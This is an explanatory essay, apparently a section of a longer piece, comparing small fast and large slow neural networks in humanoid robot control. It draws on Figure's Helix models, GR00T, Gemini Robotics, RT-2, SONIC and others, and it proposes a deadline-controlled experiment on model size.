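Robots in 2024 had good components, but they didn't run as far, turn as sharply or cope with rough ground as well as animals. A robot called Ranger walked 65 kilometres on a single battery charge and used half as much energy for its weight as a person would, but a small rock could have tripped it.

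Burden and colleagues imagine a runner built from the best part of each kind, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors all over its body, fast cables and an enormous neural network. They suspect that engineers still couldn't make it run like an animal, even in a simulation with almost unlimited computing power. They conclude that an animal's parts work together better.

This is an argument by elimination, and nobody has run the simulation. But if it is right, neither a faster loop nor a larger network will close the gap alone. Burden and colleagues recommend designing small groups of parts together, such as a joint with its own motor, spring, sensor and simple controller. The spring makes the joint easier to control, so the rest of the robot's control system has less to do.

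## Robots that put small fast models under a large slow one

Many humanoid robots now combine a large neural network that runs a few times a second with one or two smaller ones that run hundreds of times a second. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls a three-part version of this design common, and Figure's Helix is a well-documented example. The small networks do the urgent work, which is consistent with the argument for small models. But they depend on the large network for their goals, so the design is poor evidence that small models can replace large ones.

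### How Helix turns a request into movement

The first Helix, which Figure announced in February 2025, controlled only the upper body. Suppose someone asks the robot to pick up the ketchup.

1. The large model, with 7 billion parameters, receives the request, a camera image and the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers. It started out as an open model trained on images and text from the internet.
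2. About an eighth of a second later, it produces a vector, which is a list of numbers that summarises the goal. It writes the vector into memory that both networks can read.
3. The fast policy, with 80 million parameters, reads the latest vector along with the newest image and positions. It outputs 35 numbers that set the pose of the wrists, fingers, torso and head.
4. The fast policy repeats this every 5 milliseconds, about 25 times for each new vector.

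Each network has its own chip, so the large one never delays the small one. The small network also estimates what percentage of the task is complete, which makes it easier to start the next task at the right moment.

If the bottle slides a few centimetres, the fast policy can adjust the reach as soon as it gets a new image. But only the large model receives spoken instructions, and it runs eight times a second, so when the person says "no, the mustard", the robot keeps reaching for the ketchup for another 125 to 250 milliseconds.

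The split suits the chips a robot can carry. A Jetson AGX Orin can read the large model's weights at most about 14 times a second, which is fast enough to update the goal but far too slow to send 200 commands a second.

Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of movements by human operators. Whenever the predicted movement differed from the operator's, the training procedure traced the error back through the fast policy and the vector into the large model, and adjusted both networks. Nobody had to decide what each number in the vector should mean. The disadvantage is that people can't easily tell what information passes between the networks, as *Libra-VLA* (2026) points out about similar designs.

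Training also has to allow for the vector being out of date. If the large model runs continuously, the vector in use is based on an image 125 to 250 milliseconds old. In that time, a person's hand moving at half a metre per second travels 6 to 12 centimetres. If both models' images always come from the same moment during training, the fast policy might learn to get the hand's position from the vector, and would then reach for where the hand had been.

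During training, Figure therefore gave the large model older images than it gave the fast policy, with a gap matching the delay on the real robot. Figure said it did this to make training resemble real use. The gap should also train the fast policy to get positions from its own images and to use the vector for things that change slowly, such as which object to pick up.

### A third network for balance

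Helix 02, from January 2026, controls the legs as well. The fast policy now sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the balance network, with 10 million parameters, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. According to Figure, the balance network receives only the state of the joints and the motion of the body, not images. The fast policy now also receives input from cameras in the palms and from fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams.

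In the main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes. It carries out 61 actions in a row, closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands are full. Error rates and the number of attempts are not given. The Decoder also notes that the dishes were plastic and that it was unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen.

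The missing error rates matter a lot for such a long task. A robot that could never recover from a failure would complete all 61 actions in 54 percent of attempts if each action worked 99 percent of the time, but in only 4 percent if each worked 95 percent of the time. Figure says its robot does recover from errors, which would improve these odds, but one successful video doesn't show whether the robot is reliable or the attempt was lucky.

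### What Helix 2.5 changed

Figure published success rates for Helix 2.5, which it released on 17 September 2026. It tested the model in 30 rented homes near San Francisco, none of which had supplied training data. Helix 02, by contrast, had learned from data collected in the places where it would work (박, 2026, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*).

Figure compared two versions with the same design and the same training on each chore. One had also trained beforehand on Index, a large collection of recordings of human activity. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without anyone stepping in for safety.

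| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The two versions had the same design, so the gap came from their training data, not from capacity or speed. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Index gains as many hours in about 14 minutes as Figure used to train the first Helix.

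Helix 2.5 also started from random weights and learned from Index alone, whereas Helix 02 started from a model already trained on images and text. So a robot may need less knowledge from the internet to do household chores than the original design suggested. But each chore had its own separately trained weights, so the robot didn't have to work out what an unusual request meant.

This also limits what the test shows about generalisation. The model succeeded 237 times in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects, but Figure didn't test it on unfamiliar chores. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model doesn't generalise at all, which seems too harsh given those successes. The comparison also doesn't test the layers separately, so it gives no evidence that the small networks had taken over any of the large model's work.

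### GR00T and Gemini Robotics

NVIDIA and Google both published layered models in March 2025. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) combines a model that processes images and text with an action module that generates movements. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) runs a large model in a data centre and a smaller decoder on the robot. Google distilled the data-centre model from a bigger one and cut its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds.

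| Control layer | Parameters | Rate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, large model | 7 billion | 7–9 Hz | Images, wrist and finger positions, request | Goal vector |
| Helix, fast policy | 80 million | 200 Hz | Newer images and positions, goal vector | Upper-body targets |
| Helix 02, balance network | 10 million | 1,000 Hz | Joint state, body motion, whole-body targets | Motor commands |
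| GR00T N1, image and text model | 1.34 billion | 10 Hz | Images, request | Encoded scene and request |
| GR00T N1, action module | About 0.86 billion | 120 Hz | Encoded scene and request, robot state | Motor actions |
| Gemini Robotics, large model | Not published | Under 160 ms per reply | Images, request | Encoded information for the decoder |
| Gemini Robotics, decoder | Not published | 50 Hz | The large model's output | Action chunks |

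The "fast" part of GR00T N1 has about 860 million parameters (the total of 2.2 billion minus the image and text model), making it more than ten times the size of Helix's fast policy and more than four times the size of all of TurboVLA. NVIDIA reports that GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to generate 16 actions on a data-centre chip. That allows at most about 16 new plans a second, so it needs action chunks to reach 120 Hz.

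A fast model that works under a slow one isn't necessarily small. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), which examines when a fast model should consult a slow one, the fast model has 7 billion parameters, as many as the slow model in Helix.

Gemini Robotics also relies on action chunks. The robot takes about 250 milliseconds to start moving in response to a camera image, so it carries out 12 or 13 actions before it can respond to anything new. A dropped cup falls 31 centimetres in that time. This works for folding and packing, but it would work poorly for keeping a humanoid balanced.

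A walking robot can run the fast network on board while the large model runs on another machine. *TANGO* (2026) does this with a Unitree G1, a roughly child-sized humanoid. A server runs the VLA that chooses the robot's route through a cluttered space, and a separate whole-body controller runs at a high rate. Camera images take about 20 milliseconds to reach the server, but the controller can keep the robot upright without waiting for them.

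### Running the large model less often

Slowing down or removing the large model would be a good way to find out how much the small networks contribute. Figure did not report such a test in its announcements of Helix and Helix 02. Removing the large model from Helix would cut off all spoken requests, since the fast policy receives them only through the large model's vector.

Other groups have run the large part less often, with results that depend heavily on whether the fast part gets its own images. In GR00T N1, the action module receives the scene through the image and text model, so changes in the scene don't reach it until that model runs again. *Libra-VLA* describes goals passed down this way as lagging further behind as the scene changes.

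*Leap-VLA* (2026) avoids this by having the fast part process new images at every control step. If the large model runs less often, the robot's understanding of the task goes out of date but its view of the objects stays current, and its success rate falls only gradually. On a powerful desktop graphics card, a request for actions took 26.7 milliseconds, compared with 73.9 when both parts had to run each time, which is too slow to produce a new plan every 50 milliseconds.

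*Latent Bridge* (2026) uses a small network in place of the large part of π0.5 between the large part's runs. The small network takes the large part's last output and predicts how that output would have changed since. The table gives success rates on three groups of simulated LIBERO tasks, with some of the small network's information removed.

| Version of the small network | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
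|---|---|---|---|
| 148 million parameters | 99.0% | 97.3% | 93.7% |
| 19 million parameters | 99.2% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| 148 million, no new images | 98.2% | 86.2% | 65.3% |
| 148 million, no record of what changes slowly | 98.0% | 92.2% | 82.7% |

The network with 19 million parameters did as well as the one almost eight times larger. So keeping an existing interpretation up to date for a moment takes far less capacity than producing one. But the small network still needs the large part's output as a starting point, and it was trained to predict that output.

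New images made little difference in the spatial tasks but a difference of 28 percentage points in the long ones. A slow or badly informed controller could easily look harmless if it is tested only on short, simple tasks.

Raising the control rate without new information can even make a robot perform worse. *DAM-VLA* (2026) reports that the average success rate of a policy called X-VLA fell from 41 to 22 percent when its control rate rose from 25 to 100 Hz. Its success rate at wiping a whiteboard fell from 87 to 13 percent. The faster version had trained on data in which each picture was repeated several times, each time with a different correct action, and it learned to make small, hesitant movements. The fault was in the training rather than in fast control, but it shows that a robot benefits from a fast loop only if both its training and its sensors suit that rate.

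Splitting a model may not save much time if the fast part stays large. Jiang and colleagues calculated that limiting the large part of a VLA to 5 runs a second on a Jetson Thor would make action prediction only 1.46 times as fast, and a limit of 10 runs a second would make it 1.30 times as fast. Helix gains far more because its fast policy is almost 90 times smaller than its large model.

These results support the weak conclusion, that small models are enough for the fastest control layer, but not the middle one, that layered small models match large ones over a wide range of tasks. A large model still sets the goal in nearly all of these systems. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) describes the fast part of existing designs as subordinate to the slow part and dependent on its output, and proposes two models that can each control the robot alone.

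Figure's own account of Helix suggests the same. Figure says that small policies trained by imitation are fast but not general, and that Helix runs as fast as its quickest single-task policy while handling thousands of unfamiliar objects. On this account, small networks could already do single tasks, and the large model added the variety. A fairer test of the middle conclusion would replace the large model's vector with a simple code for each task, then count the tasks and objects on which the fast policy still did as well.

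### Taking out the middle layer

HomeBody, from Stanford and Caltech, keeps a large model at the top and fast control at the bottom, but drops the trained policy that usually connects them. GPT-6 Astra controls a Unitree G1 by calling five ready-made skills: picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer, taking something out of a drawer, and walking to a place.

The robot first explores the room and records it with cameras and a laser scanner. Astra chooses where the robot should look, then builds a simulated copy of the room from the recordings. When someone gives the robot a job, Astra picks a skill and a target, then uses the result and a new image to decide what to do next.

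In one demonstration, a person asks for their medicine, which is out of sight. Astra uses stored pictures to find the right drawer, has the robot fetch the medicine, and then has it throw away a carton that has gone off. In another demonstration, the robot collects coffee bags and throws away old milk and juice cartons. Huh and colleagues did not collect training data in the kitchen or train a new policy.

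Fast control still runs below Astra. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines itself up with the handle by sight, hooks it and walks backwards, and it can try again if it misses. 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* describes grasping by visual servoing (repeatedly correcting the hand's position from camera images), while whole-body motion control carries out the movements. Astra is too slow to do this itself, as its five-second run with the four-legged robot showed.

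智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that HomeBody is slow and that its videos are heavily sped up. The clip of the robot taking something out of a drawer plays at 14 times normal speed and then at 4 times. The two demonstrations don't show how often the robot fails.

The closest evidence on success rates comes from a simulation of the same type of robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models write and run code to control a G1 in ten tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, could keep its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model in HomeBody, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

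Success varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano and at adding numbers on an abacus. But all the models together got only 5 dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none loaded all the laundry into a washing machine. Results were similarly uneven on a real robot arm, where 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

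Helix 02, which uses a trained policy as its middle layer, did load a dishwasher at least once. The comparison is loose, because Figure's robot had better hands and had trained on data from that kitchen. Still, these results suggest that a general model can often replace the middle layer when the hard part is deciding what to do, as with coffee bags and cartons, which are easy to grasp and hard to break. They suggest it can do so much less often when the hard part is the contact between hand and object.

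The middle layer could also return in a form that the robot learns while it works. In *ATLAS* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 plans for a real G1 robot, which learns a skill from one video of a person and one instruction. A fixed whole-body controller and a second, adjustable network run on the robot, while a separate computer runs the slower models and updates the adjustable network. With this setup, the robot has carried boxes and written "Atlas" on a whiteboard.

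## Where larger robot models do better

Extra parameters seem to help a robot more with unfamiliar things than with things it has practised. Few experiments test this well. Companies that build a larger model usually change its training data at the same time, and many simulators pause while the model computes, so a large model's slowness doesn't affect its results.

### Bigger networks for balance

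One of the cleanest comparisons comes from the lowest control layer, where the networks are smallest. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to make a Unitree G1 humanoid copy recorded human movements. The network receives the movement to copy and the robot's state over the last ten steps. It outputs a target angle for each joint, like the policy that made a four-legged robot walk with eight commands a second.

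The training data contained 611 hours of movement, including walking, dancing and sword fighting, or more than 100 million frames. The researchers tested networks of several sizes on 7,016 clips of movements not in the training data. A clip counted as a failure if the height of the robot's pelvis, hands or feet was ever off by more than 25 centimetres.

| Parameters | Clips copied successfully | Average position error |
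|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 98.0% | 27.7 mm |
| 42 million | 99.6% | 23.8 mm |

The clips last about 8 seconds on average, so the small network failed roughly once every 6 minutes and the large one once every half hour. This qualifies the weak conclusion, because a network with about a million parameters can copy most movements but one with 42 million does so more reliably.

Even the larger network is tiny compared with a VLA, and its size hardly limits its speed. The training movements have 50 frames a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds per frame. A Jetson AGX Orin could read the network's 42 million parameters, at 2 bytes each, in about 0.4 milliseconds. A separate network that plans the movements takes about 12 milliseconds on an Orin and can update its plan every 100 milliseconds.

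More training data and more computing each raised the success rate too, with the biggest gains on unfamiliar kinds of movement. Luo and colleagues increased the data from 4 million frames to 100 million, and the computing from about 2,000 to 21,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics chip).

Changing the simulator affected the success rate almost as much as changing the network's size. In a second simulator, the large controller succeeded on 98.5 percent of the same clips, 1.1 points lower than in the first. Making the network 35 times larger had raised the success rate by only 1.6 points. The real robot completed 123 of 124 movements.

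A network trained on many movements can also outperform a controller built for just one. Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller built for walking, at commanded speeds of up to 5 metres per second. SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86, mostly because OpenHomie fell at speeds above about 2 metres per second. The two were trained on different data with different methods, so the result doesn't show how much size contributed. OpenHomie also stopped improving when trained on more than 8 GPUs, which suggests that extra computing helps little when the task is narrow.

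### Unfamiliar objects and unusual requests

The best evidence on unfamiliar objects is fairly old and comes from Google's tests of RT-1 and two versions of its 2023 successor, RT-2, on real robots. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) credits RT-2 with pioneering VLAs by training a 55-billion-parameter model of images and text to write robot actions as text. RT-1 had only 35 million parameters and learned from the same robot demonstrations, but it lacked RT-2's knowledge from the internet.

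| Type of task | RT-1, 35 million | RT-2, 12 billion | RT-2, 55 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Requests that need outside knowledge or reasoning | 17% | 40% | 60% |

On familiar tasks, having about 1,500 times as many parameters did not improve performance. The large models did far better when the objects or surroundings were new, and their advantage was even greater when the request was unusual, such as moving a banana to the number that is the sum of two and one.

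These differences combine the effects of size and internet knowledge. The researchers partly separated the two by training a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2. With the same internet knowledge, it scored almost 20 points lower than the 55-billion-parameter version on unfamiliar objects and surroundings. When they trained the smaller version on robot data alone, it succeeded 9 percent of the time. The internet knowledge therefore made the larger difference, and a bigger network made better use of it.

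The 55-billion-parameter version did better than the smaller models even though it was slower. It ran in a data centre and chose one to three actions a second, compared with about five for the 5-billion-parameter version. But the objects in these tasks mostly stayed still, and the result would probably have been different with a rolling ball.

### Long tasks and large datasets

*SmolVLA* (2025) presents an open-source VLA designed to be cheap to train and run. The standard version has about 450 million parameters. Its developers also trained a smaller and a larger version and tested all three on LIBERO, the simulated tasks that TurboVLA nearly mastered. The table also includes π0, the well-known predecessor of π0.5.

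| Model | Parameters | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, small | 0.24 billion | 89% | 63% |
| SmolVLA, standard | 0.45 billion | 93% | 71% |
| SmolVLA, large | 2.25 billion | 93% | 77% |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 90% | 73% |

Increasing model size from 0.45 to 2.25 billion parameters didn't help with short tasks but may have helped with long ones. Each long-task score comes from about 100 trials, so a 6-point gap could be chance, though the 14-point gap between the smallest and largest versions probably isn't. LIBERO's simulator pauses until the model responds, so these scores don't penalize slow models.

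The standard version also beat π0 on a cheap real robot arm, scoring 78 percent to π0's 62 over three tasks. π0 got a perfect score for moving a cube into a box but did much worse at stacking and sorting. A compact VLA can therefore match a model seven times its size on tasks both were specifically trained for.

A high score on LIBERO doesn't show that a model can cope with new conditions. LIBERO-Plus, an independent evaluation from October 2025, changed details such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position. Success rates fell from 95 percent to below 30 percent, even though several of the models had billions of parameters.

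The strongest claim for larger models comes from Generalist AI, an American company that sells robot models and so has a commercial interest in the result. In 2025 it announced GEN-0, trained on about 270,000 hours of data from real robots and people handling objects. The company reported that a network with 1 billion parameters stopped learning from new data early in training, while one with 6 billion kept benefiting from it. It also reported that networks with 7 billion or more could learn a new task with only a little extra training.

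Generalist AI kept the data equal across networks, which makes this a better comparison than most. But it mainly measured each network's error in predicting the next action in a task left out of training. A small drop in that error could lead to many more finished tasks or hardly any more, and the measure doesn't penalise late predictions.

Differences in training data may explain the apparent conflict between GEN-0 and SmolVLA. SmolVLA learned from about 23,000 recorded attempts at tasks, a tiny fraction of GEN-0's data. A small network may learn everything useful in a small dataset but fall behind a larger network when there is far more to learn. *SmolVLA* attributes the limited generalisation of TinyVLA, another model with under a billion parameters, to a lack of robot data in training.

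Newer training methods can also outweigh size. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model, trained mostly on video, that took first place on RoboLab-120, a leaderboard hosted by NVIDIA. It has less than half the parameters of the previous best open model and runs up to 3.95 times faster. The two models also differ in design and data, so a larger version of FLUX 3 Action might still do better.

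For a long task on a layered robot, the link between the layers may matter more than the size of either. Luo and colleagues had a VLA control the G1 through SONIC. In one task, the robot had to pick up a can, walk to a bin, open it with a foot pedal and throw the can in. It succeeded in 6 of 10 trials when the VLA sent goals in a compact code that SONIC had learned during training, and in none when the VLA sent explicit body poses.

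### How large robot models have become

The participant in the online discussion said that the largest robot models usually have fewer than 10 billion parameters, far fewer than language models, and took this as a sign that robotics may be quite easy. The participant admitted to being behind on the literature. RT-2 was already an exception, and several more appeared in 2026.

NVIDIA's DreamZero is a 14-billion-parameter world action model, which means it predicts future camera images as well as actions. According to a post on Amazon's AWS blog, ordinary VLAs produce actions without predicting what will happen next, and predicting images makes a robot's movements steadier. If so, some of the extra capacity is used for prediction. But the robot may not need all of that capacity while it works. Zhao's 16-billion-parameter model also learned to predict video, but it skips that step when it controls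 a robot.

Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes a 19-billion-parameter model that handles text, images, video and robot actions in one network. Reka argues that every handoff between specialised models adds delay, and that each specialist receives only a narrow request. The first point is weak for a robot like Figure's, whose handoffs take almost no time, while a Jetson Thor would need about 140 milliseconds just to read Rho-1's weights once, at 2 bytes each. The second point is stronger. If someone warns the robot that a cup is hot, a separate fast policy can adjust its grip only if the large model's message includes that detail.

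Amazon's FAR-1 is the largest of the new models. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026), it has 62 billion parameters, and about 2 billion of them convert images into tokens and back. The other 60 billion form a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts, only some of which run for each token, so the model's total size is a poor measure of how much computation it does per step.

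Amazon says FAR-1 produces 34 tokens from a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds. If the model generates them one at a time, it has less than 6 milliseconds for each. In 6 milliseconds, a B100 can read about 24 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, and a Jetson Thor about 0.8 billion. So FAR-1 probably needs data-centre chips to reach that speed, unless a very small share of its experts runs for each token or it generates several tokens at once.

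FAR-1 is also mainly a perception model. It labels objects, estimates distances and predicts how a scene will change, and Amazon intends it as a base for systems that navigate and handle objects. It outputs text, images and depth maps, and at about five replies a second it would need a faster controller underneath. On one test of outlining objects in pictures, it scored 58.1, against 54.1 for Meta's SAM 3, a specialised model with under a billion parameters. The gain is small for so many parameters, but FAR-1 also does many things SAM 3 can't.

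News reports in December 2026 said that FAR-1 was on 500 robots. Amazon has more than a million robots, but 虎嗅网's *亚马逊披露仓库机器人规模* (2026) reports that only a few thousand are arms that pick things up. The trial would be substantial if those 500 robots are arms, but tiny if they are the kind that carry shelves.

Even Amazon's cloud business expects some computing to happen outside the data centre. Sri Elaprolu, who leads a team there, described shrinking a tested model by lowering its precision so that it fits on the robot. 智东西's report of the conversation, *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026), adds that real-time movement and safety responses need computing on the robot itself.

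Natura-1, from the startup Nature Will, is a better counterexample to the participant's remark because it controls robot hands directly. DoNews describes it as a mixture of experts with 50 billion parameters, based on a million hours of human experience. Koetsier (2026), in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*, reports a control loop of 100 milliseconds, or 10 Hz. If each run takes the full 100 milliseconds, the model is probably too slow to catch a slipping cup. Finger motors normally have their own, much faster feedback loops, which could hold a grip steady in the meantime but wouldn't detect the slip.

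So "usually under 10 billion" still fairly describes VLAs that run on a robot, but not the largest robot models. The participant also bet that no robot model exceeded 1,000 billion parameters, and none of these specialised models is close to that size. General language models that can also control robots, such as GPT-6 Astra, may be larger.

The small size of robot models is weak evidence that robotics is easy. A designer whose model has to answer in 50 milliseconds on a battery-powered chip will choose a small one even if a larger one would make better decisions. Robot data has also been scarce. Figure's first large network learned robot control from about 500 hours of recordings, too little to make good use of many more parameters. Recent models are larger and were trained on much more data, as we would expect if a lack of data had kept earlier models small.

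### Knowing more or moving better

Defenders of small models can accept nearly all of this evidence. They reply that a large robot model is large because it has to contain knowledge about many things, not because its movements are harder. A robot that puts the same bottle into the same box all day needs almost none of that knowledge.

RT-1 supports this reply, since it has 35 million parameters and did as well on familiar tasks as a model with 55 billion. If working out how to do a fixed job takes a large model, engineers can distil the result into a small one.

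Amazon uses both narrow and more general models in its warehouses. An arm called Robin lifts parcels from a pile, and its model only has to predict whether a grasp will hold. Engineers trained that model on records of real attempts, which raised the success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent. Another arm, Sparrow, handles many different products, and Amazon uses a more general model for it so that engineers don't have to write separate rules for each product.

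A third arm, Vulcan, takes products out of crowded compartments. In early 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 percent. But about 19 percent of requests went to a person because the robot couldn't find a workable plan. If all the remaining requests led to attempts, about 7 percent of all requests failed once the arm was moving. Most failures therefore came before the arm moved, and a faster control loop would not have prevented them. A larger model might have if the robot had misunderstood the scene, but not if the product was out of reach.

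But few jobs stay fixed. In the harder tests with unfamiliar backgrounds, RT-1 succeeded only 9 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the largest RT-2. A new tablecloth may be enough to make a familiar job unfamiliar. A factory can control its lighting and retrain the robot when something changes, but a household can't easily do either.

SONIC also complicates the reply, because it improved with size even though it doesn't recognise objects or understand words. Part of the reason may again be variety, since its training covered 8,447 kinds of movement. Training networks of different sizes on walking alone could show whether the extra capacity improves each movement or only lets the network learn more of them.

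### A test with equal deadlines

The dispute needs an experiment that varies size and keeps everything else the same:

1. Train one design at several sizes, from about 10 million to 10 billion parameters, on the same robot data and the same images and text. Train each until it stops improving.
2. Run all of them on the same onboard computer.
3. Set a deadline for each action, and let the world keep moving. If a model is late, the robot continues with its previous command.
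4. Test each model on familiar tasks, then on new objects, rooms and requests.
5. Repeat everything with shorter and longer deadlines.

The deadline rules out some model sizes. This table gives the largest model whose weights a Jetson Thor could read once in the time available, at 2 bytes per parameter. Real models would have to be smaller, because arithmetic also takes time.

| Deadline | Largest possible model |
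|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.7 billion parameters |
| 20 ms | 2.7 billion |
| 100 ms | 14 billion |

If models need to be large mainly to hold broad knowledge, success on familiar tasks should level off at a small size, while success on unfamiliar tasks should keep rising with size until the models become too slow to meet the deadline. If the movements themselves require a large model, success on both kinds of task should keep rising with size. If delay matters most, the best size should shrink as the deadline gets shorter, even on unfamiliar tasks. The fighting game and the trading test imposed this kind of time pressure, but neither involved controlling a physical body.

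The same test should include a layered robot whose large and small networks share the one computer. Otherwise, it would compare only single networks, and most people who favour small models for fast control don't propose using a single network for everything.

The test would be expensive but possible. Reliably telling a 90 percent success rate from a 95 percent one takes about 430 trials of each model. Testing six model sizes on two kinds of task would take about 5,200 trials for each deadline, fewer than the roughly 6,000 that Google's researchers ran for RT-2.
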